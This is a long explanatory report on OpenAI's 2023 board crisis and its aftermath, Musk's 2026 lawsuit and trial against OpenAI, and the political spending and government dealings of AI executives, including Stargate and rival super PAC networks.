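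More than 750 employees, about 95% of the staff, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Colleagues called and messaged some who hesitated, pleading with them to sign. Murati signed first. The letter criticised the directors for replacing her, although she had been reluctant to do the job and had given them much of the evidence behind Altman's dismissal. On Monday morning she told Microsoft's chief technology officer that the board was close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed too.

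### Why the board gave way

By then Toner thought the company would fall apart unless the directors undid the dismissal, which she called "Control Z". At a meeting that weekend, executives had told the board that OpenAI's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, and Toner had replied that it could be consistent. Her reply follows from OpenAI's own documents, because a charity set up to make AGI safe should prefer closing its company to building something dangerous. Many people nevertheless took it as proof of fanaticism.

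Microsoft's offer largely removed that option. If the staff had scattered, the directors might have slowed the work or passed it to people they trusted more. But if the staff moved together to Microsoft, the same people would build the same technology under the same leader, and no charity would have power over them. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reported Toner's testimony that the offer "changed the calculus for us". This best explains why directors who were willing to see OpenAI destroyed still gave in.

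Sutskever also changed his mind. He had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. Brockman's wife, Anna, came to him at the office and begged him to reconsider. He later said he believed OpenAI "would be destroyed" if Altman did not return, and Fortune (2026) reported similar testimony at the trial. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which the mission would require the company's destruction, but he did not think this was such a case. He also said he had not worried about losing his shares.

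Nobody knows whether 750 people would have gone to Microsoft. Resigning would have meant giving up shares in an $86 billion company or trusting Microsoft to replace them, a much bigger sacrifice than signing a letter. Aprill and colleagues observe that the protest would have meant more if the employees had not stood to make money from their shares. The directors could have published their evidence and waited a week, but that would have risked the whole organisation on a guess about its staff, and they had already guessed wrong about Murati.

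In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had doubted that a threat to leave could restrain whoever ran OpenAI. In 2023 a threat to leave by almost the whole staff secured Altman's return, but they made it to protect him from the board that was supposed to restrain him.

Nadella has denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. He may well not have demanded it, since he could get much of what he wanted whether Altman returned to OpenAI or moved to Microsoft. But he took an active part in the crisis, and he and Altman drafted a public statement together while it was going on.

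### The new board and the missing report

Altman refused to return unless the directors who had dismissed him resigned. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief technology officer of Facebook, joined as chairman, along with Lawrence Summers, a former president of Harvard. Before the deal, Altman had texted Nadella a proposal for exactly this board, with himself as chief executive and Taylor in charge of the investigation. McCauley later testified that when the board had considered Taylor earlier, she had worried that he would defer to Altman.

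Microsoft also had a say in the choice of directors. Nadella opposed one candidate, Diane Greene, because she had worked for Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*. Microsoft itself received a non-voting observer seat. In his message to staff on returning, published in Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman thanked Taylor, Summers and Chesky for putting their lives on hold to support the mission. Taylor and Summers were about to oversee an inquiry into whether the board had been right to dismiss him. Altman had helped to choose them, which is unusual for a chief executive under review. They may still have been fair, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence.

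The departing directors had made an independent investigation a condition of leaving. Two people say Altman feared that just having an investigation would make him look guilty, but he denies this. The parties settled on a "review" of "recent events", and on 8 December the new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents.

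In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of about 800 words of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that trust between Altman and the board had broken down, and that the board's public statement had accurately given its reasons. It found that the directors had acted within their powers but too quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI's board declared full confidence in him and restored his board seat.

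Altman's supporters wrongly treated this as an acquittal. Hardly anyone had argued that the law required the board to dismiss him. The important question was whether he had misled the directors. The summary does not address individual allegations, but it does confirm that the board gave its real reason when it said he had not been candid.

People involved in the inquiry have said that WilmerHale never wrote a report and instead briefed Taylor and Summers orally, partly on the advice of the two men's personal lawyers. Taylor says the briefings made a written report unnecessary. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received such a briefing, and a person with direct knowledge called this a lie. Reporters had earlier assumed that a full report existed. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted one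 and that OpenAI had not published it.

Six people close to the inquiry alleged that it seemed designed to limit transparency. One employee said the investigators cared about the events of that November, not Altman's longer record. Lawyers who worked on the inquiry insist that it was independent and followed the facts. Private companies often keep such findings oral to limit liability, but OpenAI was a charity with a public purpose. A written report would have let later directors check the investigators' reasoning.

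### Coup, dismissal or struggle for control

Lehane's explanation, that effective altruists had staged a coup, spread fastest. Thiel had prepared Altman to believe it by warning him, at a dinner in Los Angeles shortly before the dismissal, that Eliezer Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company", according to The Decoder's report on Hagey's book. Some facts fit Lehane's explanation. Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder, and the directors were quick to consider a merger with Anthropic.

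But the facts about the dismissal itself fit this explanation badly. Sutskever, who supplied the main dossier, opposed the merger. Murati, who supplied most of his evidence, described her concerns as "completely management related". The directors chose her to run the company when she was already in charge of OpenAI's products, which would have been an odd choice if they wanted to stop its work. WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The complaints about GPT-4 and India do not contradict that finding, because they were mainly about whether Altman had told the truth about safety procedures, which could concern any director, effective altruist or not.

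Mowshowitz argues that the board had ample reason to dismiss Altman but handled the dismissal badly. People on both sides of the dispute agree that it was handled badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Nadella called it "amateur city". The directors prepared no public explanation, did not secure Murati's open support and gave the company's largest investor almost no warning. They feared that Altman would block them if he heard of the plan. That justified keeping it from him on Thursday, but it did not justify refusing to explain the decision on Saturday, after he had been fired.

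According to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey, who interviewed dozens of insiders, emphasises power struggles. Her reporting is the most useful on causes because it identifies Murati as a central source, explains the board's silence, and shows that Altman tried to remove a director just before the directors removed him. The dismissal could have been both justified and part of a struggle for control. Sutskever waited for a favourable majority, but his timing does not affect whether the examples in his memo were true. The most likely explanation is that the directors had good reason to distrust Altman, had weaker proof than they thought, and feared they might soon lose their majority.

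Farrow and Marantz give the fullest account of the memos and discovered that nobody wrote up the review. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they treat the dismissal as a way to understand Altman's character. Hao begins her book with the dismissal, as Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) notes, but she uses it to show how few people control the technology. Her emphasis is a useful correction to the others, because even with a flawless board and an honest chief executive, the decision would have rested with a handful of people whom the public did not choose.

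Altman denies that he is dishonest. Under oath he said he believed he was completely trustworthy, Bloomberg reported, and he rejected the charge that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). He says his commitments changed because the field did, and he attributes much of the criticism to a habit of avoiding conflict, especially early in his career. That habit could explain why two researchers each left his office believing they were in charge, but it does not explain the alleged remark about McCauley, which started a conflict. When the directors pressed him after the dismissal to admit a pattern of deception, people on the call heard him say he could not change his personality. One director took this to mean that he would go on lying. Altman does not recall the remark and suggests he may have meant that he tries to unify people.

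Altman has been franker about the board. He said on a podcast that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. In court he added that, technically, the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors.

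Some of Altman's defenders do not claim that he is always accurate. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI director, says that he is not a Machiavellian villain but gets so caught up in his own sales pitches that he believes them. Several investors think his critics are naive to expect anything else from a chief executive, and Conway points to OpenAI's success. The staff and investors who wanted him back have become much richer. But the directors dismissed him over what he had told them, and the company's later growth does not show whether that was true.

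## The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Two and a half years after Altman's return, Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley repeated their complaints about him under oath. They were witnesses in Musk's lawsuit over a separate accusation, that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he had helped fund into a business that made them and others rich. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late, and no court has decided whether his accusation was true.

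### What Musk claimed and what he wanted

Musk's main claim was that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust. Anyone who accepts money under such a trust must use it for the stated purpose. Musk said he had given $38 million for a nonprofit that would develop AI safely for everyone's benefit, and that Altman and Brockman broke the trust by moving the nonprofit's staff, technology and value into a company. He also claimed unjust enrichment, which means keeping a gain one has no right to, and accused Microsoft of knowingly helping to break the trust.

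OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy answered that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). In its 2025 court motion, OpenAI had also argued that Musk could not sue over the cash because, legally, he had not donated it. The motion relied partly on rulings about donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that owns the money and passes it on at the donor's suggestion. The argument bears on who may hold a charity to its promises.

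In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary company, because whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but also saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial, and Bloomberg reported that she saw "considerable evidence" that Microsoft had known of wrongdoing. Her ruling means only that a jury could reasonably believe the claim.

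Musk asked for up to $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, all of it for OpenAI's charitable arm. The sum was almost 4,000 times what he had given, because it was based on the defendants' gains rather than his losses. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, which it had completed in October 2025. Microsoft held 27% of the new company, and a full victory for Musk would have disrupted every investor's holdings.

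### The $97 billion bid

Musk also tried to buy OpenAI while he was suing it. In February 2025 a group he led offered $97.375 billion in cash for OpenAI's operating assets, as Mathews (2025) reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI*. The group, which included the investment firms 8VC, Vy Capital and Valor Equity Partners, wanted access to OpenAI's books and set a deadline of 10 May. Altman refused on social media almost immediately.

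OpenAI's board unanimously rejected the offer, and the company called it a "sham bid" meant to obstruct its fundraising, according to Fortune (2025). A public offer can obstruct fundraising even if the bidder never expects to pay. OpenAI was then planning its conversion, which raised the question of what the charity should receive for giving up some control. Anyone who thought it was getting too little could now cite the $97 billion offer. The named investors and cash price suggest, but do not prove, that the bid was more than a stunt.

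In August 2025 OpenAI told the court that Musk had disclosed under oath that he had contacted Zuckerberg about financing the bid, CTV News reported in *Musk sought Zuckerberg help for OpenAI bid, court filing shows*. *2 years after Musk challenged Zuckerberg to a cage match* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes their messages, which the court later unsealed. On 3 February 2025, a week before the bid became public, Zuckerberg texted Musk to offer help against online threats to Musk's staff in the US government. Musk asked whether he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", meaning its intellectual property. Zuckerberg suggested discussing it live, and Musk proposed to call him the next day. Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter or joined the bid.

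The request fits badly with Musk's case, because he was asking a court to keep OpenAI a charity while inviting the head of a competing company to buy its technology with him. The best defence of the bid is that it might have left the charity with a great deal of cash, but the buyers would have owned the technology. Musk's lawyers called his exchanges with Zuckerberg "tangential and prejudicial" and wanted them kept out of the trial. They had a point about the political chat, but the bid was plainly relevant because OpenAI's defence was that Musk wanted control. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 his lawyers accidentally opened the door to evidence about the bid by failing to object to a document during his cross-examination.

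### Musk on the stand

The trial opened on 27 April. Gonzalez Rogers had split it into liability and remedies phases and had given the nine jurors only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). Claims about trusts belong to equity, a branch of law in which judges traditionally make the decision.

The judge also excluded the danger of human extinction from AI, the subject that had first brought the founders together. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, wanted experts to testify about it and told her, "We all could die." She found it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same field despite those risks, and Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported her remark that people did not want to put humanity's future in his hands. Her decision kept the trial to its legal questions, but the jury therefore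 heard little about whether the founders' stated fears had been sincere.

Musk testified for three days. He told the jurors that the case was very simple, because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, was most damaging when he questioned Musk about a document that Altman had forwarded to him, which outlined a for-profit company supervised by the nonprofit. Musk said he "didn't read the fine print, just the headline", according to Reuters' *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI* (2026).

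Reuters dates the document to 2017, but Piedmont Exedra dates it to 2018. The later year fits better because in August 2017 the founders were still bargaining over a company that Musk would run, and OpenAI created its capped-profit company in March 2019, about half a year after the later date. Either way, Musk had the outline at least five years before he sued.

Musk explained that Altman and others had reassured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, and that outside investment was acceptable as long as returns were capped. For that reason, he said, the investments of 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him. When Savitt pressed him, he said it depended on how high the cap was. That is a sensible view, since a cap of a thousand times the investment hardly restrains an investor, while a cap of twice the investment does. But it turned a matter of principle into a dispute about a number that is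 usually in the fine print.

Savitt also questioned Musk's motives. He got Musk to confirm that Tesla, SpaceX and xAI are for-profit companies. Musk also acknowledged that xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own, which he called standard practice. OpenAI's lawyers showed messages suggesting that Musk had tried to poach OpenAI's staff while he sat on its board, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Other messages suggested that Zilis, who was by then an OpenAI director and is the mother of four of his children, kept him informed after he left. If so, that would weaken his claim that OpenAI had deceived him about its plans.

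Altman told the court that Musk was acting out of jealousy. He said he had kept Musk informed until Musk founded a competitor, and that Musk had accepted the plans until ChatGPT succeeded. Musk may have been jealous and still had a good claim. Fortune's Jeremy Kahn wrote during the trial's first week that he had long assumed "the lawsuit itself was the whole point".

### Altman on the stand

The trial gave Musk's lawyers a good opportunity to damage Altman, if that was the aim. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) said that nobody had more to lose than Altman, because even a victory would bring scrutiny of his leadership while OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public.

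Sutskever testified on 11 May that he had spent months gathering evidence of what he described as Altman's deception and poor management, according to Gold, Delouya and Eadicicco in *‘Are you completely trustworthy?’*. Altman took the stand the next day. Molo first asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, then whether he always told the truth. Altman said he typically did but had told the occasional lie, Daily Journal reported. Most people would have to give the same answer, so it proves little about his honesty.

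The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Molo then named Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley and asked whether Altman agreed with their testimony that he had lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it. He attributed his 2023 dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown of trust. It is hard to believe that a defendant did not know what his former chief scientist had said about him the day before.

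Molo then turned to Altman's 2023 testimony to a US Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. Altman confirmed in court that he holds an indirect interest through Y Combinator, which he had not mentioned to the committee. His statement was true of shares in his own name, but senators who wanted to know whether he stood to profit would have needed to hear about the indirect interest too. Molo also raised OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has invested. Altman said that he had fully disclosed these conflicts and had stepped out of decisions where appropriate.

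The most revealing exchange about power concerned OpenAI's present structure. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, oversees the company's chief executive, and Altman was chief executive of both. Asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line, Altman resisted the question for a while before saying, "I have no present intent of doing so." The question was slightly unfair, because the directors would decide whether to dismiss him. But three of the four directors who dismissed him in 2023 had lost their seats, and Altman testified that he had wanted a new board that "would work with me".

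Altman was more convincing about money. Molo suggested that OpenAI could have stayed a pure charity and raised money from donors, as Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could have brought $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy, referring to the value of the Foundation's stake in the company. He was very probably right, since donors had given OpenAI about $133 million in its first five years, but his answer does not establish that the charity still controls what it owns.

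### What the testimony added

Journalists had reported much of the case against Altman before the trial, often from anonymous sources. At the trial, four named people stood by their accounts under oath, faced questions from hostile lawyers, and could be prosecuted for lying. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it looks, because much of Sutskever's evidence had come from Murati, and Toner and McCauley had relied partly on his memos. The two directors' own experiences, such as the safety approvals that Toner checked herself, are stronger evidence because they did not depend on Murati.

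Testimony also helped explain older documents. In a 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman how AGI connected to his political goals. Readers could only guess what they meant until Altman told the court that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. An interviewer might have learned this from Altman, but probably would not have obtained Musk's texts to Zuckerberg, which neither man had much reason to publish.

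Historians will need the transcripts, because the press reports contain mistakes. Bloomberg reported that Murati described Musk as "creating chaos" among OpenAI's executives. In other coverage, she says this about Altman, which is almost certainly correct, since she joined OpenAI after Musk had left its board.

### The verdict

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 on the morning of 18 May. At 10:23, while Judge Gonzalez Rogers was holding a hearing on possible remedies, a court official handed her a note and she announced that there was a verdict. All nine jurors had found that Musk sued too late. She adopted the finding as her own and dismissed his claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman,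 2026).

Musk had filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, and the time limit was three years. That period generally starts when a person discovers the wrong or should have discovered it, so the jurors had to consider what Musk knew, or should have known, by August 2021. By then Altman had sent him the outline of the for-profit company, OpenAI had created it, and Microsoft had invested its first $1 billion.

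Musk's lawyers needed to show a betrayal recent enough for the lawsuit to be timely. Molo argued that OpenAI gave up its commitments to safety and to sharing its technology after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. He also argued that Altman and his colleagues had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" after they created the for-profit company in 2019. That charge made the betrayal seem worse but also suggested that Musk had waited longer to sue.

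The question about timing came first on the verdict form, and jurors who answered yes did not have to answer the others, according to a Chinese-language analysis on the legal site Mondaq. The jury therefore did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman broke it or enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft helped, and it made no finding on Altman's honesty.

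Both sides claimed more than the verdict supports. Savitt told reporters it confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but suing late doesn't prove a bad motive. Musk wrote that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep the looting quiet for a few years, according to DW. But he lost because the jurors thought he had known enough to sue earlier, or should have. If OpenAI had kept its plans quiet, the time limit for suing would probably not have started to run.

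### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff summed up his response to the verdict in one word, "appeal". Musk will have a hard time winning, because appeal courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and what he knew by 2021 is a question of fact. The use of an advisory jury adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision.

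Musk could not immediately appeal as of right because other parts of the case were still open. He and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of harming competitors by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by making exclusive deals over technology and compute. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has counterclaims over the 2025 bid and what it calls harassment by Musk. In July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to seek a settlement, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

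The day after the verdict, Musk asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. According to the Mondaq analysis, written some months after the trial, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), from 26 November, mentions only his statement that he would appeal. As of early December 2026, he has most likely not yet done so. His companies will probably face OpenAI before another jury before any appeal is heard. A Texas court has set 15 March 2027 for the trial of their separate claim that OpenAI and Apple shut competing chatbots out of the iPhone, though Apple has settled.

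## AI executives, the Trump administration and campaign money

Musk and Altman also competed for Donald Trump's favour while fighting each other in court. Musk spent more than $250 million to help Trump win the 2024 election and then worked in the White House for several months. Altman had long supported Democrats and in 2016 had called Trump "an unprecedented threat to America", but after the 2024 election he gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. By June 2025 Musk had left Washington and was quarrelling with the president in public, while Altman was planning a huge data centre in Abu Dhabi with Trump's support.

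### Gifts, jobs and phone calls

From January to May 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary team that cut federal staff and spending, while his own companies held large federal contracts. In June he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, and Trump answered that cancelling those contracts would be an easy way to save money. Musk's campaign donations had got him an office in the White House but gave him no leverage over Trump once the two disagreed.

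David Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, lasted longer as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He said at Davos in January 2026 that worrying about safety was a "self-inflicted injury" that could make America lose the AI race. Critics objected that he was shaping policy for an industry in which he had invested. Sacks answered that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. He has also accused the leading AI companies, Anthropic above all, of seeking rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. According to McHugh, Sutton and colleagues in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, he was still making that complaint after the 2026 elections, though he had left his post by then.

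Before September 2025, the largest political donation by Brockman, OpenAI's president, was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. That month he and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The couple supplied almost a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of that year, according to News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (2026). Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics* reports that Brockman told WIRED he gives to shape AI policy, not to help a party. That may well be his motive, and he gave another $25 million to a group that backs candidates of both parties. But MAGA Inc. exists to help Trump and his allies, regardless of why its donors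 give.

Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, about the same as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so the gift does not explain his access to Trump. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a campaign-finance group's case against the industry, says that Trump dropped the usual limits on such gifts and made the fund an invitation to bribery. If so, $1 million was closer to the minimum needed to compete for Trump's favor than to an amount that would secure it.

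Altman was unusually good at getting on with whoever held office. He visited Joe Biden's White House at least half a dozen times, helped develop Biden's executive order on AI safety, and called it a "good start". Trump repealed the order on his first day, and Altman now calls Trump's approach "a very refreshing change". He says that he and Trump speak a few times a year and that "you can just, like, call him". Altman says he changed his mind about Trump because he had watched him more carefully.

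J. D. Vance worked at one of Peter Thiel's investment firms, and Thiel later put money into Vance's own fund. In 2021 Thiel took Vance to meet Trump, whom Vance had once harshly criticised, and he gave about $15 million to a super PAC that supported Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Vance would probably not have won that seat without Thiel's money and Trump's endorsement. Thiel said he would not fund candidates in 2024, the year Vance was elected vice president. In February 2025 Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Thiel would agree, but so would Sacks and most of the administration, so the speech is weak evidence that Vance takes instructions from Thiel.

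The evidence about Palantir, the data company that Thiel chairs, also rests mostly on timing. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. in December 2024. Four months later Palantir won a $30 million contract to build a system for tracking deportations, according to Particle's *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*. But Palantir had sold software to the same immigration agency for more than a decade, under presidents of both parties, and would have been a likely winner even without the gift.

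### From ChipCo to Stargate

The best case for studying an executive's influence on government is Stargate, because Altman asked two administrations for similar things and got different answers.

In the autumn of 2023, Altman began recruiting for a plan later called ChipCo. Gulf states would pay tens of billions of dollars for chip factories and data centres, some of them in the Middle East. One OpenAI director understood that Altman did this without telling the board. By February 2024, according to the Wall Street Journal, he had in mind an investment of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, more than Japan's annual economic output. Many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the newspaper.

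Altman's most important contact was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, whom he has called a "dear personal friend". Tahnoon oversees the intelligence services of the United Arab Emirates, runs its state-controlled AI company G42 and controls $1.5 trillion of the country's wealth.

Biden's officials worried about giving Tahnoon access to advanced chips. The UAE's telephone and data networks relied heavily on equipment from Huawei, which has ties to the Chinese government, and US intelligence agencies feared that Chinese engineers would use the chips. A monarchy could also seize a data centre on its own soil and train powerful models there, which would raise the risk of the "AGI dictatorship" that OpenAI's founders had feared in 2017. Exports of the most sensitive technology needed White House approval, and the administration withheld it. A senior Commerce Department official told Altman,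 "We're not going to be building advanced chips in the U.A.E."

Altman's Gulf ties also complicated his attempt to get a security clearance. A staff member at RAND, a research organisation that helped with the process, wrote that Altman was trying to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" from foreign governments and that the UAE had given him a car. Altman withdrew from the process. He will not say what Tahnoon has given him, but says OpenAI requires him to tell the company about any gift from a potential business partner.

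The answer changed within days of Biden's departure:

- On 16 January 2025, four days before the inauguration, Tahnoon paid $500 million for a stake in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, as the Wall Street Journal later reported.
- On 17 January Altman and Trump talked by phone for 25 minutes. They discussed announcing a version of ChipCo at a moment that would let Trump take the credit.
- On 21 January, Trump's second day in office, Altman stood in the White House and announced Stargate, a $500 billion joint venture to build AI data centres across the United States. One of the first investors was MGX, an Emirati fund that Tahnoon chairs.
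- In May the administration rescinded Biden's export restrictions, and Altman travelled with Trump to the Saudi royal court. About a week later Altman presented a plan for a Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. It would cover seven times the area of Central Park and use roughly as much electricity as Miami.

The $500 billion was a target for private investment over several years, and the government did not promise any of it. Trump mainly supplied publicity and the prospect of fast permits. Musk, who had just begun working for Trump, wrote the next day that the partners did not "actually have the money". His rival Altman told him he was wrong. Trump stood by the project, even though Musk had an office in the White House and had spent a quarter of a billion dollars supporting him.

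These dates don't prove that Tahnoon's payment bought a change in policy. The White House has said that Trump takes no part in his family's business deals, and no published evidence connects Altman to the payment. Trump also had other reasons to drop the export rules. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, Gulf rulers were promising large investments in the United States, and Sacks argued that Arab governments would buy from China if America refused them. Trump would probably have dropped the rules even if Altman had never called. Altman contributed by having a very large plan ready at the right moment and letting the president present it as his own.

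Altman also didn't get everything he had asked Biden for. The Abu Dhabi campus will run imported chips, whereas ChipCo would have made chips as well. The deal is still a large concession, and one former OpenAI executive called it "the most reckless thing that has been done". Critics of the location had worried about espionage, but military attack proved a more immediate danger when Iran bombed American data centres in Bahrain and the UAE early in 2026.

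Anthropic needed money on the same scale, and in a 2025 memo Amodei told his staff that it would also seek investment in the Gulf, from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators", but thought Anthropic could not easily stay at the frontier without the money. He still opposed building large training centres in the Gulf. The distinction is real, because a government can send soldiers to a data centre on its territory but gains no such power by owning a few per cent of a company. It also left Anthropic free to take the money. Altman had faced a similar question in 2018, when he joined an advisory board for a Saudi city project days after a Saudi hit squad murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. He left the board as the crown prince's role in the murder became clearer, but a consultant recalled that he kept asking whether he could still take the prince's money.

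### Two rival networks

Donations to Trump could influence the White House, but Congress and the states write the laws, and in 2025 AI executives and investors began spending on congressional and state races too. They copied the strategy of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured strict rules and reward allies in both parties.

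Leading the Future started in August 2025 and favors light federal regulation that would override stricter state laws. Its largest named donors include the Brockmans, the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and Ron Conway, who helped Altman regain his job in 2023. According to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), one arm of the network supports Democrats and another Republicans. A nonprofit called Build American AI runs issue ads and does not have to name its donors.

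A few months later, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First in response, to support candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. It has one super PAC for each party and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

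Official filings give smaller figures than the announcements. Leading the Future said it had commitments of $140 million. By 14 October 2026, its main committee had reported receiving $75.98 million and paying out $52.16 million, according to Libnanews' *Élections américaines*. Of the money paid out, $47 million went to other committees, so adding its payments to theirs counts the same money twice. The gap doesn't prove that the group exaggerated, since some of the money may have gone to affiliates and some donors may have broken their promises. Brockman, for example, had planned to give a further $25 million but withdrew after OpenAI employees objected to the group's attacks on a New York candidate.

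Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules because the public cannot see which suppliers ultimately received the money. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

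### Company money and personal money

Journalists often write that "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" fought each other in the elections. The records describe something less tidy.

| Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Greg and Anna Brockman | MAGA Inc. | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| OpenAI, the company | Super PACs of this kind | Nothing, according to its stated policy |
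| Anthropic, the company | Public First Action, the nonprofit | $40 million |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's super PAC network | $1 million |
| Anthropic employees, in one quarter of 2026 | Public First's super PAC network | $2.15 million |

OpenAI does not finance Leading the Future, but its president was one of the group's largest donors and presumably had the company's interests in mind. At Anthropic, by contrast, the company gave a great deal and its chief executive gave fairly little. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported Amodei's personal gift, and Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* gives the employees' total.

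Anthropic (2026) says that it gave both of its $20 million donations to Public First Action for public education and policy work, and that the group may not use them to influence any election. The first news reports missed this restriction. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates. The restriction matters legally but less in practice, because a group that can pay for its education work with Anthropic's $40 million can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates. An advertisement about the dangers of AI may also help a candidate who campaigns mainly on that issue.

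The Campaign Legal Center counts both sides together and says that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to elect candidates who would advance their preferred policies. The total is a useful measure of how much AI money entered politics, but it is misleading as evidence of a single influence operation, because the donors spent much of the money opposing one another and some of it came on the condition that it not be spent on elections.

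### What the money achieved

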